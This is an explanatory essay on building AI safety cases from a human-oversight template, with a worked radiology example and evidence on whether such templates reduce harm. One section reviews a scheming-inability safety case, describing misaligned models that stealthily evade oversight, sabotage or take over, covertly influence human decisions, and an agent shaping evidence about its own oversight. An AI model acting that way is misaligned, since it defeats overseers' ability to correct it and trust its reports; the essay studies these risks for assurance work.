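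Several texts require more than a description. The AI Act requires overseers to *have* the necessary competence, so claiming it on a form does not fulfil the duty. But none of the items compared here sets a share of errors that people must catch. The usability standard for medical devices is more concrete because it requires manufacturers to evaluate the interface with users. An employer preparing for December 2027 could go beyond the wording of Article 26 by keeping each overseer's results from a planted-error test and a practice stop, although the Act does not guarantee that an inspector would accept them.

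## How does a completed template enter a safety case?

After a planted-error test and a practice stop, an employer still has to connect the results to the harm it wants to prevent. A safety case does this with an explicit argument. Gaube and colleagues offer their template for documentation, audits and risk management. Using its entries in a safety case goes beyond those purposes and borrows from the practice of safety engineers.

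The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the 1957 fire at Windscale. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the thinking behind them. The regulator sets a goal, and the organisation that builds or runs the system works out how to meet it and argues that it has done so. That organisation can also find out who does the work, how much time they have and who gives them orders, so it is the right one to describe these working conditions.

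### Four uses for one entry

Suppose a hospital's template contains the entry "Radiologists read no more than 12 head scans an hour". The hospital can use this entry in a safety case in four ways.

| Use | Wording in the safety case (illustrative) | What the hospital then has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Context | This case covers shifts on which radiologists read at most 12 head scans an hour. | Stop relying on the case on busier shifts |
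| Assumption | Radiologists will continue to read at most 12 an hour. | Name someone to check that this stays true |
| Claim | The roster keeps every radiologist at or below 12 an hour. | Supply evidence, such as rosters and time stamps |
| Source of a defeater | In January, some radiologists read 16 an hour. | Answer the doubt, narrow the claim, or justify accepting the risk |

Context limits what the case covers. If radiologists read 16 scans an hour one afternoon, the conclusion does not apply to that afternoon. An assumption supports the conclusion, so if it is false, the conclusion may be false even for shifts the case covers.

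Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for autonomous systems, say that a claim becomes an assumption when nobody justifies it. An author who cannot find evidence for a claim can therefore relabel it as an assumption, which makes the safety case look more complete without making it stronger. A reviewer can guard against this by asking what would follow if each assumption were false, and who would notice.

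Template entries are not sorted into these categories. In Gaube and colleagues' form for head scans, the role description for reporting radiologists includes the "ability to recognise AI failure modes". In a safety case, this description becomes a claim, and much of the argument may depend on it. The form cannot serve as evidence for the claim, because writing that radiologists recognise the tool's failures does not show that they do. The form also lists automation bias and alert fatigue as risks, and both are reasons to doubt the claim.

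### An argument about missed haemorrhages

The form describes a tool that flags head CT scans with suspected bleeding, moves them up the radiologists' worklist, marks the suspect regions and drafts a report. A radiologist decides what the report says and signs it. The argument below uses entries from that form, but all its numbers and its restriction to day shifts at one hospital are invented.

The top claim is that, on day shifts, radiologists who use the tool report at least 95 percent of the acute haemorrhages visible on head scans. The context, taken from the task layer, is that the hospital's own radiologists read the scans, have had formal training on the tool, and use its current version with the current scanners. Four subclaims support the top claim.

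| Subject | Subclaim (illustrative) | Template entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool | It flags 92% of acute haemorrhages on this hospital's scans | AI system | A trial on past scans with confirmed diagnoses |
| Detection | Radiologists report 99% of the haemorrhages that the tool flags and 60% of those it does not | Abilities | A test on scans with known answers, including some that the tool got wrong |
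| Authority | A radiologist can change any draft and sign the report without approval; the clinical lead can suspend the tool within 30 minutes | Authority; types of intervention | A log of changed drafts; a practice suspension |
| Time | Radiologists have at least 5 minutes per head scan on 95% of day shifts | Procedural constraints | Rosters; time stamps from the image archive |

The numbers for the tool and for detection give the expected share of missed haemorrhages:

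Share missed = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)(1 − u)

Here a is the share of haemorrhages that the tool flags, r is the share of flagged haemorrhages that radiologists report, and u is the share of unflagged ones that they report. The result is 0.92 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.40, or about 4.1 percent. Out of 1,000 haemorrhages, radiologists would wrongly dismiss about 9 that the tool flagged and overlook 32 that it did not flag. The top claim therefore depends mainly on what radiologists do when the tool does not flag a haemorrhage. If a and r stay the same, u can fall to 49 percent before the miss rate exceeds the hospital's limit of 5 percent.

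This calculation also shows how large the test has to be. If radiologists find 30 of 50 unflagged haemorrhages, the true share could plausibly be from 46 to 72 percent, which includes values below the required 49 percent. If they find 60 of 100, the range is about 50 to 69 percent, which is just high enough. But if the tool misses 8 percent of haemorrhages, it takes about 1,250 haemorrhages to collect 100 unflagged ones. A hospital with 400 haemorrhages a year would need about three years, so it would probably have to borrow scans from other hospitals or the vendor.

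The formula does not include time or authority, but whether its result applies to the hospital depends on both. If radiologists had five minutes per scan in the test and have three at work, nobody knows whether they still find 60 percent of the unflagged haemorrhages. If radiologists cannot change the draft report, finding a haemorrhage is not enough to get it reported.

The hospital also has to argue that the subclaims are sufficient together, a justification that Bloomfield and colleagues call a *side claim*. Trying to write one shows that the top claim covers only the report. A radiologist may report the bleeding correctly, but the emergency doctor may not see the report for two hours. Gaube and colleagues' form lists failures to communicate critical results among the risks of the task. If the hospital wants to claim that patients get treatment in time, it needs another subclaim about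 how urgent findings reach the treating doctor.

Someone also has to justify the figure of 5 percent. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They found that people often argue in safety cases that an AI system is no worse than some baseline without establishing how safe the baseline is. Suppose radiologists at the hospital missed 7 percent of haemorrhages before it bought the tool. A rate of 5 percent would show an improvement only if the hospital counted misses in the same way and the earlier radiologists had similar patients and as much time. Even a fair comparison would not show whether 7 percent had been acceptable.

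### Two defeaters

Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, though the claim may still be true.

Automation bias undercuts the detection subclaim. Radiologists in a test know they are being checked, and they may look harder at unflagged scans than they do in routine work. In the British breast-screening study described earlier, readers found far fewer of the cancers that the AI missed when they worked with it than when they worked alone. If the hospital's radiologists found 40 percent of unflagged haemorrhages in routine work instead of 60 percent, the overall share missed would rise to 5.7 percent, and the top claim would be false.

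The hospital could ask a colleague to reread unflagged scans without the tool, but this would take a lot of work. If one head scan in ten shows a haemorrhage, 1,000 scans contain 100 haemorrhages. The tool fails to flag 8 of them, and radiologists overlook about 3 of those 8. A colleague would have to reread around 900 scans to find those 3. If radiologists detected only 40 percent of the unflagged haemorrhages, the colleague would find about 5, a difference that could easily be chance. Hiding the tool's markings until the radiologist has recorded an opinion might reduce the bias, but the tool also reorders the worklist, so a scan's position could already reveal the tool's assessment.

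The other defeater concerns scans read at night. According to Gaube and colleagues' form, a hospital may send scans outside normal hours to an external company, which may use a different AI system. Suppose 40 percent of haemorrhages arrive at night and the company's radiologists miss 10 percent of those. The share missed across all hours would then be about 6.5 percent, which would rebut a claim that covered the whole day.

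Limiting the claim to day shifts removes this defeater, because the claim no longer covers the scans the company reads. But the safety case then leaves out patients who arrive at night. The hospital should include "day shifts" whenever it quotes the result, and it needs a separate argument for the night. The company would have to supply many of the entries for that argument, including how much time its radiologists have and whom they call about an urgent finding.

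### Results that would reopen the case

The argument describes particular people using one version of a tool, and both will change. Lee and colleagues found that at most 10 percent of the studies they reviewed linked safety claims to monitoring during use and to decisions about how to act on the results. Under their templates, authors must state which changes require a new validation. The hospital's list could look like this.

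| Monitoring result (illustrative) | Part of the argument affected | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model, or the hospital installs a new scanner | The tool; detection | Repeat both tests before relying on the case again |
| The share of scans that the tool flags moves by more than a quarter for two weeks | The tool | Check recent scans against confirmed diagnoses |
| Radiologists have less than 5 minutes per scan on more than 5% of day shifts in a month | Time | Add staff, or withdraw the claim until the workload falls |
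| A practice suspension takes more than 30 minutes | Authority | Correct the cause and repeat the practice |
| A third of the radiologists have left since the last detection test | Detection | Test the new radiologists |
| Staff confirm 9 or more missed haemorrhages in a quarter | Top claim | Review the whole case, and consider suspending the tool |

The count of missed haemorrhages measures the harm most directly, but it gives warning slowly. With 100 haemorrhages on day shifts each quarter and a miss rate of 4.1 percent, the hospital should expect about 4 misses a quarter, and chance alone would produce 9 or more in about 2 percent of quarters. If the miss rate doubled, the count would reach 9 in only about 44 percent of quarters, so the hospital could easily wait six months for the warning. These figures also assume that every miss is discovered, but some patients will have their next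 scan elsewhere or not at all.

Reading times and flag rates are better early signals than missed haemorrhages because they can change long before enough misses accumulate to reveal a problem. Gaube and colleagues' form lists changes in alert rates and reporting times among the signals that systemic overseers review weekly or monthly and after incidents or updates. It also includes a warning that combined figures can hide clinically important errors. For example, a monthly average of six minutes per scan could hide three-minute readings every Monday morning, so the time subclaim refers to shifts rather than to a monthly average.

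### People as part of the setting and as a safeguard

Existing methods for AI safety cases overlap somewhat with the template. They describe people both as part of the setting in which a system is safe and as a safeguard against its errors.

Lee and colleagues treat the setting as a limit on the claim. One type of claim they describe, the *constrained claim*, states that a system is safe only under certain conditions, such as when authorised employees use it with text from internal sources. In a stricter version, the system must detect when it has left its tested limits and then stop, reduce what it does or hand over to a person. A safety case that relies on such a handover needs a template entry showing that somebody will be there with enough time to take over.

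Habli and colleagues at the University of York also require an argument for what happens outside the intended setting. Their BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") method links several arguments. The top one is about ethics. The next is about the whole system in its organisation, and covers staffing levels and whether people rely too much or too little on the AI. The arguments below that are about the AI models themselves. A hospital that followed this structure would have to state what its radiologists do when scans arrive faster than planned, as well as on a normal shift.

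The York researchers' analysis of intravenous drugs in intensive care shows the danger of describing a setting only by its official procedures. The standard procedure requires a nurse to have a written prescription before giving a drug. In an emergency, a doctor may tell the nurse to give the drug immediately, with the prescription to follow. An AI system that waits for an electronic prescription would fit the procedure but could delay treatment for the patients who need it soonest. If a template entry recorded only the official rule, people using it in a safety case would not see this hazard.

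People can also serve as a safeguard. Lee and colleagues describe a *barrier argument*, in which several independent safeguards protect against the same harm. If an automatic filter fails, a human reviewer may still catch the problem. As with layers of oversight, this reasoning overstates safety when the safeguards tend to fail together. Suppose the hospital's radiologists miss 7 percent of haemorrhages without the tool, and the tool alone misses 8 percent. If these misses were independent and detection by either were enough, only about 6 haemorrhages in 1,000 would get past both. The figures in the earlier argument give 41 in 1,000. The misses are not independent, because some scans are hard for both the radiologist and the tool, and the radiologist sees the tool's opinion before deciding.

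Habli and colleagues include respect for human autonomy in the ethics part of the BIG argument, and point out that it also matters for safety, because people who cannot exercise their own judgement are a weak check on an AI system. They give the example of an organisation in which staff do not feel safe disagreeing with the AI. The hospital could support its authority entry with records of what happened to radiologists who overrode the tool and turned out to be wrong.

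Their ethics argument also covers whether any group bears the risks of a system without sharing its benefits. Gaube and colleagues' form lists scans taken after an operation among those the tool handles badly. If the tool helps most patients but makes errors more likely for people who have just had brain surgery, an overall miss rate of 4.1 percent could hide this. The hospital would need a separate miss rate for those patients or a rule that radiologists read their scans without the tool.

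Bloomfield and colleagues give people in the workplace less prominence. Their templates, which the consultancy Adelard produced for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors, sensors based on machine learning, and later changes to the system. None is mainly about operators or their organisation. The part on hazard analysis has a heading for suitably qualified and experienced people, but only as an input to the analysis. A completed human-factors template could supply information about operators and overseers that these templates do not cover directly.

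Their advice on using templates also applies to the human-factors form. They contrast a template for a will, where the user only fills in details, with a looser structure that leaves most of the thinking to the user. For autonomous systems, they recommend the looser kind, with the issues behind each part explained. A hospital that filled in the human-factors template like a will could complete every field without knowing which entries its conclusion depended on.

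### The unspecified "deployment Y"

A safety case published by Google DeepMind shows what can happen when a strong conclusion depends on people nobody has described. It concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, an AI model from 2025, and the risk of *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports on a review of the argument by six people outside the company, who each spent about one day a week on it for three months.

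DeepMind's top claim was that "AI model X in deployment Y" would not cause severe harm, even if the model was *misaligned*, meaning that its goals conflicted with its developers' intentions. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need to be able to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans to cause such harm, and would also need at least basic situational awareness, which includes knowledge of its own deployment. DeepMind then used test results to argue that the model lacked the necessary stealth or awareness.

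The part of the argument about stealth relies on human oversight. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight of employees has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI model under similar oversight would need similar skill to get past it. Under weaker oversight, a less stealthy model could succeed, and a test showing that the model is less stealthy than the best humans would not be reassuring enough.

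The reviewers used *Assurance 2.0*, a method in which they look for defeaters until no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Robin Bloomfield, who helped develop the method, took part in the review, so the team's good opinion of it is not independent evidence. The team's main finding about people, which anyone can check against DeepMind's argument, is that DeepMind stated that the case applied to "internal deployment" without specifying which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight. The phrase could refer to DeepMind alone or to all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome.

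Most of the missing details that Barrett and colleagues list have a place in the 2026 template.

| Detail missing from the safety case | Place in the template |
|---|---|
| Which teams use the model, and for which tasks | Task; human(s) |
| How independently the model works | AI system: level of autonomy |
| Who reviews its work and who approves its actions | Oversight personnel: responsibility and authority |
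| How problems reach someone who can deal with them | Oversight organisation: reporting mechanisms |
| How quickly people can intervene, and how they switch the model off | Intervene: types and timing |
| How many copies run at the same time | No prompt of its own |

The last row matters because ten reviewers might cope with twenty copies of a model but not with two thousand. A company using the template for AI agents would have to add the number of copies itself.

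The reviewers also wrote a *counter-case*, a structured argument that a safety case has not justified its conclusion. They argued that DeepMind's comparison between AI models and employees is weak. An AI model can produce work faster than people can review it, many copies can share the same fault, and companies have a financial reason to relax the checks. The people checking the work can also become tired, rushed or too trusting. In one of DeepMind's tests, according to the reviewers, models influenced human decisions undetected 35 to 56 percent of the time.

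Some of their historical examples are less convincing. To show that severe harm does not require exceptional stealth, Barrett and colleagues cite the faulty CrowdStrike update that disabled 8.5 million computers in July 2024. They also cite a 2012 error at the trading firm Knight Capital that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. But the reviewers defined severe harm as more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, so the Knight Capital loss falls below their own threshold. Both events were accidents, so they show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls, but not how often someone who intended harm could get such a change accepted.

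DeepMind had already identified several of these doubts, including that people might trust an AI model more than a colleague. It still expected the case to hold in the near future, and applied it to immediate successors of the model within four months. Barrett and colleagues objected that the company had neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They argued that a case with unanswered defeaters can support deployment only if someone has assessed the remaining doubts and openly accepted them. They also wanted measurable conditions for ending the case early, such as a change in where the company uses the model.

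Whether the criticism is fair depends partly on the purpose of DeepMind's paper. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a deployment or had published it as exploratory research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment. A research paper that demonstrates a form of argument can reasonably leave "deployment Y" as a placeholder, but a company that relies on the argument to give a model to its staff has to replace the placeholder with actual teams, permissions and overseers.

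DeepMind clarified the intended meaning of the top claim before the reviewers began and had a chance to comment on a draft of their paper. As the reviewers understood it, the company had worded the claim broadly on purpose, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. This makes the description of oversight even more important to the case.

A completed template at the start would probably have saved the reviewers some work. They spent part of their four person-months reconstructing how the system might be used and how it could cause harm. They write that with closer cooperation, they could have returned the case and asked for the missing information before examining the evidence in detail.

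They would still have needed proof that the oversight worked as described. Barrett and colleagues ask developers for records of actual runs, monitoring output, examples of failures and near misses, and evidence that the controls were in use in the setting the case covers. Suppose a template states that an engineer approves every change an AI agent makes to the company's monitoring software. Reviewers would need to see how many changes each engineer approves a day and how many planted faults the engineers catch. They would also need to know whether the agent helped write the tool that counts those faults, because the agent could then have influenced the evidence about its own oversight.

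## Does completing a template make a deployment safer?

Nobody knows yet. The only direct evidence comes from Gaube and colleagues, who tried their own template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. Sub-teams of co-authors with expertise in each domain completed the forms. They report that the template helped them think about the purpose of oversight, clarify who was responsible for what, and identify risks and dependencies that people might otherwise have overlooked.

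Nobody analysed the same systems without the template, so the exercise cannot show what the teams would have found without it. The hiring team might have noticed its diffusion of responsibility just as easily by thinking about the system for an hour. The paper reports no measure of harm and no case of two teams completing the template for the same system, which would have shown whether they agreed. The exercise does show that experts can complete the template for four very different uses of AI and find it worth doing, though these experts had helped to design it. No independent use seems to have appeared by October 2026, seven months after the preprint.

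A completed form can reduce harm only if people find problems by completing it, their organisation fixes those problems, and the fixes work. If all problems are equally harmful:

Share of harm avoided = share of problems found × share of those fixed × share of their harm that the fixes prevent

Suppose a team using a template finds 60 percent of the problems in a deployment, the employer fixes half of them, and each fix prevents half of the harm from that problem. The employer avoids 15 percent of the harm. If its usual documentation would have revealed 40 percent of the problems, the employer would have avoided 10 percent of the harm anyway, so the template adds only 5 percentage points. These figures are invented, but they show how a template that is clearly better at revealing problems could have a small effect on harm. The closest real evidence comes from older methods, mostly in hospitals.

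### Finding problems

In *failure mode and effects analysis*, a team maps a process step by step, lists the ways each step could fail, and scores each failure. Hospitals have used the method since the early 1990s, but according to *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), nobody had formally tested the validity of its results.

Two teams at two English teaching hospitals separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Researchers compared the teams' lists of possible failures with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of the incidents, or 59 percent, though with so few incidents the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 77 percent. Seven of the other nine incidents were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure.

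The two lists also differed, with 50 possible failures on each but only 17 on both. This overlap gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. The second team listed 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34 percent. If its 50 failures were also 34 percent of all possible failures, the total would be about 147. The two lists together contained 83, so about 64 were on neither. The estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure was equally easy to think of. In practice, teams tend to think of the same obvious failures, which would make the true total higher.

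This result applies fairly well to the template, because both methods rely on a small group's knowledge of its own workplace. The template's prompts may help by reminding people to consider authority or working time, although the published hiring form has no entry for the overseers' authority, even though the template prompts for it. The template doesn't use scores, so it avoids one weakness of the older method. Users of that method multiply scores for severity, probability and detectability, so a severe but rare failure (8 × 3 × 8) can get the same priority as a mild but frequent one (3 × 8 × 8).

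Experienced specialists can disagree even when they look at the same work. In *Reliability and Validity of Six Selected Observational Methods for Risk Assessment*, 12 ergonomists watched recordings of ten repetitive manual tasks and rated the risk with six structured methods. The researchers measured agreement with *kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce:

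Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two teams each record, for 100 deployments, whether a technician may stop the AI system alone, and they agree on 80. If each team answers "yes" 80 percent of the time, they would agree on 68 by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.38. The ergonomists' kappa ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 across the six methods, using a version that gives partial credit for near agreement. When they rated the same recordings again, their agreement with their own earlier ratings was only somewhat better.

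Judging strain from a video is quite different from describing an office. Teams will probably agree more easily on facts, such as who has the password, than on whether a manager has "adequate" training. But until two teams complete the template for the same deployment, an auditor has no basis for assuming that a different team would have given similar answers.

A study of safety cases in Britain's National Health Service is more encouraging. In *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023) followed clinical teams at nine hospital sites as they wrote safety cases for parts of patients' care, such as prescribing on admission or handovers between day and night staff. They conducted 143 interviews and analysed 13 completed cases. The cases that gave a count identified between 5 and 99 hazards, with a median of 22. One participant described learning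 for the first time, after years in the hospital, about things that colleagues did. The study is good evidence that describing work carefully can reveal problems, though it too had no comparison group.

### Fixing what people find

The NHS teams could deal with some of these problems themselves, including poor communication and unclear responsibility. They could not solve others, such as too few staff, computer systems that could not exchange data, and delays in discharging patients. The hospital's board could not solve some of these either. Observers noted that one group did not write down certain changes it wanted, because it knew they were impossible.

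Several teams hoped that a written safety case would get their managers' attention, and one told its board that its processes were unsafe. Managers did not always respond as hoped. They had to choose between addressing hazards that might cause harm and incidents that already had, and one manager compared this to waiting for a death before paying for a pedestrian crossing. Some worried that the press would obtain the documents, or that money would go to whichever part of the hospital happened to have a safety case.

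Much of this applies to AI deployments, because the person filling in the form cannot change constraints such as minutes per case, staffing and bonuses. Most employers would also have less help than the NHS teams, which initially had training, a reference manual and a support team of clinicians and experts. But an employer that completes a template before deployment can still delay or cancel the AI system, whereas a hospital cannot stop admitting patients while it hires more nurses. The employer loses that advantage if managers have signed the contract and announced the launch before anyone starts on the form.

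In *Changing the patient safety mindset*, Sujan and Habli (2023) still argue for safety cases in healthcare. They note that manufacturers of health IT have had to submit them to the NHS in England since 2013, but with a narrow focus on technology and limited organisational support. On that view, the NHS findings partly reflect how little support hospitals give the method.

### Evidence on harm

None of the 13 NHS safety cases contained an unambiguous claim of safety backed by a strong argument. The teams were much better at describing hazards than at showing that they had controlled them, and some listed their project's activities instead of stating how safe the care now was. Some sites claimed improvements, but statistical analysis did not always support these claims.

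Controlled research gives little reason to expect that completing a template makes a deployment safer, although it concerns programmes broader than a template. The review *Defining and Measuring Organizational Transformation in Health Care* covers an evaluation of Britain's Safer Patients Initiative, which compared 4 participating hospitals with 18 others. Only 1 of 11 changes in survey measures favoured the participants. A programme with no effect would produce at least one favourable result about a quarter of the time if the measures were independent and each tested at the usual 5 percent level.

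Another review, *Interventions to improve team effectiveness within health care*, describes training, including checklist-guided briefings, for surgical teams in American veterans' hospitals. Delays and equipment problems decreased, but teamwork and safety climate did not improve significantly. We can infer little about templates from these results, because a template may go unused for months, whereas a surgical team can use a checklist at every operation.

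Evidence about AI oversight is also limited. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for language-model applications, notes that most independent evaluations of oversight mechanisms have taken place under simulated conditions.

### Could a template do harm?

The history of safety cases suggests that an ineffective form can do harm beyond wasting time. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) severely criticised the aircraft's safety case. In his account, the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was already safe, so their work became a paperwork exercise and missed the danger that destroyed the plane. A long document produced this way can do harm by reassuring people who might otherwise have looked for the fault. Length was also a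 problem in the NHS, where one safety case ran to 360 pages with its appendices.

People can misuse any method, and faults are even harder to find with no description at all. These points defend the template only if the form makes it easy to recognise when a team has filled it in without examining the deployment. Each entry that a safety claim depends on would need dated evidence, such as the result of a practice stop. The form would also need a list of unsolved problems, including those nobody on the team can fix, with the name of a manager who has to accept or remove each one by a set date. An auditor could then ask what the organisation had changed because of the form. If it had changed nothing, either the deployment had no faults or the team was only filling in boxes.

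Ben Green argued in a 2022 paper that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight of government algorithms that policies expect of them, and that these policies therefore help governments justify using flawed algorithms. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* also questions whether oversight adds real protection or merely persuades people to trust AI.

Suppose a town council scores residents for benefit fraud and wrongly flags many innocent people. It appoints a trained overseer with the authority to clear anyone on the list, and it fills in every field of the template. The form could look excellent, but nobody named on it has the authority to question whether the council should be scoring residents at all. Green's objection would still apply even if the overseer were better trained.

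Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. To meet his objection, the template would need to open with a field for the reasons to use AI for this task, the alternatives, and the results that would make the organisation abandon the plan. It would also have to name someone with the power to refuse, preferably someone who did not choose the system. Gaube and colleagues accept that meaningful oversight is not achievable in some cases, but their template has no prompt for deciding not to deploy. A council determined to use its fraud score could still write a persuasive justification, so residents would need to be able to read the form and challenge it.

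Even an accurate form soon goes out of date. The form for a deployment with all three kinds of oversight has 28 components. If each has a 3 percent chance of becoming false in any month because a model, a supplier or a member of staff changes, the employer should expect about 5 false entries after six months, and the chance that the whole form is still true is less than 1 percent. Competence entries can become false even when nobody leaves, because reviewers may lose skill as an AI system takes over more of their work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) also describes this risk.

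Giving each entry its own expiry date and owner is better than rewriting the whole form every month, which would only create more paperwork. An entry on the overseer's skill could expire after six months or as soon as the vendor changes the model, while an entry on reporting lines might stay valid until the next reorganisation. The form should also show the model version and the staff it describes, so that readers can quickly tell whether it still applies.

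### Checklists, tests and the pass mark

A regulator cannot wait for better evidence before it starts inspecting, so it needs some way to judge whether oversight is good enough. In their paper on testing compliance with the AI Act, Langer and colleagues compare two approaches. In one, an auditor with a checklist might confirm that the overseer knows about the tendency to trust AI too much, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. This is quick, but nobody can say when the list is complete, because one could always add more items, such as the overseer's skills or the longest permitted shift.

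An empirical test, such as one with planted errors, measures oversight directly, but it requires people trained in user studies, and its results may not hold in another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for example by running a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. The later version, *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements*, also raises the question of when to update the tests.

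Some requirements are easy to check. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches Article 14 to verification methods. One is to confirm that a person can take control at any time, and a practice run can test this. The paper also calls for an assessment of whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary, which is much harder to answer with a yes or no. Existing software gives employers little help with that assessment. According to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026), many tools that help companies work out their duties stop where compliance starts to require a lot of evidence.

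Even after a good test, someone has to decide which score is acceptable. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that cannot all be met at once, that people's awareness of their own bias is hard to measure, and that the oversight needed depends on the risk. Without a concrete standard, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could defend whatever it had done as the best possible option.

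Suppose a regulator required overseers to catch 80 percent of errors and tested each overseer with 40 planted errors. Someone who catches 80 percent on average would reach the required 32 only about 59 percent of the time, while someone who catches 70 percent would pass about 11 percent of the time. The regulator would also need to limit false alarms.

The mark would also be a poor guide to harm. An overseer who catches 80 percent of the errors of a model that is wrong in 10 percent of cases leaves errors in 2 percent of cases. An overseer who catches only 30 percent of the errors of a model that is wrong in 1 percent of cases leaves errors in 0.7 percent. The regulator would pass the first deployment and fail the second, even though the second is safer (ignoring needless overrides). A better rule would limit the errors that remain after review, separately for each affected group. Choosing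 that limit means deciding how much harm is acceptable. Psychologists can inform that decision but should not have to make it alone.

### A trial that would settle more

Researchers could begin with a cheap experiment to test whether the template helps teams find problems. They would write a file on an imaginary workplace, including manuals, rosters and interview notes, and build in 12 faults, such as a stop command that works only on weekdays. Some teams would analyse the file with the template and others without it, for the same number of hours. If teams without the template found 5 faults on average and teams with it found 7, with a standard deviation of 2, about 17 teams in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

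A field trial would have to follow, because people can fix a fault in an imaginary workplace without spending money or staff time. The researchers would recruit employers about to introduce the same hiring system, pair them by size and number of applicants, and randomly choose one from each pair to complete the template. The other would use its normal documentation, with the same number of staff hours and outside advice, so that extra attention alone could not explain the result. The trial would assign whole organisations because colleagues in one office could tell each other what the template covers. *The design of the SAFE or SORRY? study* (Van Gaal, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2009) describes a trial that assigned groups rather than individuals, for a programme to prevent harm in hospitals and nursing homes.

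At each employer in the template group, two teams would complete the form without consulting each other. The managers would receive one of the two forms, chosen at random. An independent safety monitor would read the other and pass on anything urgent, and the researchers would compare both forms at the end.

| Step | What the researchers would measure |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Kappa for factual entries in the two forms; problems that appear in only one |
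| Finding | Problems found by each employer, confirmed by assessors who do not know its group |
| Fixing | Confirmed problems fixed after 3, 6 and 12 months, checked in practice rather than on paper |
| Oversight | Planted errors corrected; correct scores needlessly overridden; time and effort per file |
| Harm | Suitable applicants wrongly rejected, judged by a panel that does not know the employer's group |

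The oversight measures roughly follow *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), which recommends measuring detection, intervention quality, time, mental workload and recovery instead of only checking that an approval button exists. Field access for months at a time is realistic. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), though not a trial of this kind, is a three-month study of tutors who review students' conversations with an AI system.

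Suppose employers in the comparison group correct half of the planted errors on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between employers. The researchers would need about 128 employers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 60 percent. Matching employers in pairs could reduce this to about 68 employers (34 pairs) if the results within pairs have a correlation of 0.5.

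Rare harms would take far longer to study. To detect a 20 percent fall, the researchers would have to wait for about 350 cases in the comparison group. If each of its 34 employers had one serious case a year, that would take about ten years. In the earlier example, the template reduced harm only from 90 to 85 percent of its original level, and detecting that would take nearly 150 years. Wrongful rejections are a more practical measure because they are common. If 10 percent of rejections were wrong in the comparison group and 8 percent in the template group, the panel would have to review about 3,200 rejections from each group, or just under 100 per employer. It would have to review more if employers differed a lot.

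The result would be useful even if harm did not fall, because the separate measures would show where the process had failed. If employers with the template found more problems but fixed no more of them, rewriting the prompts would be a waste of time. The researchers should next test giving the team a budget and the power to delay the launch.
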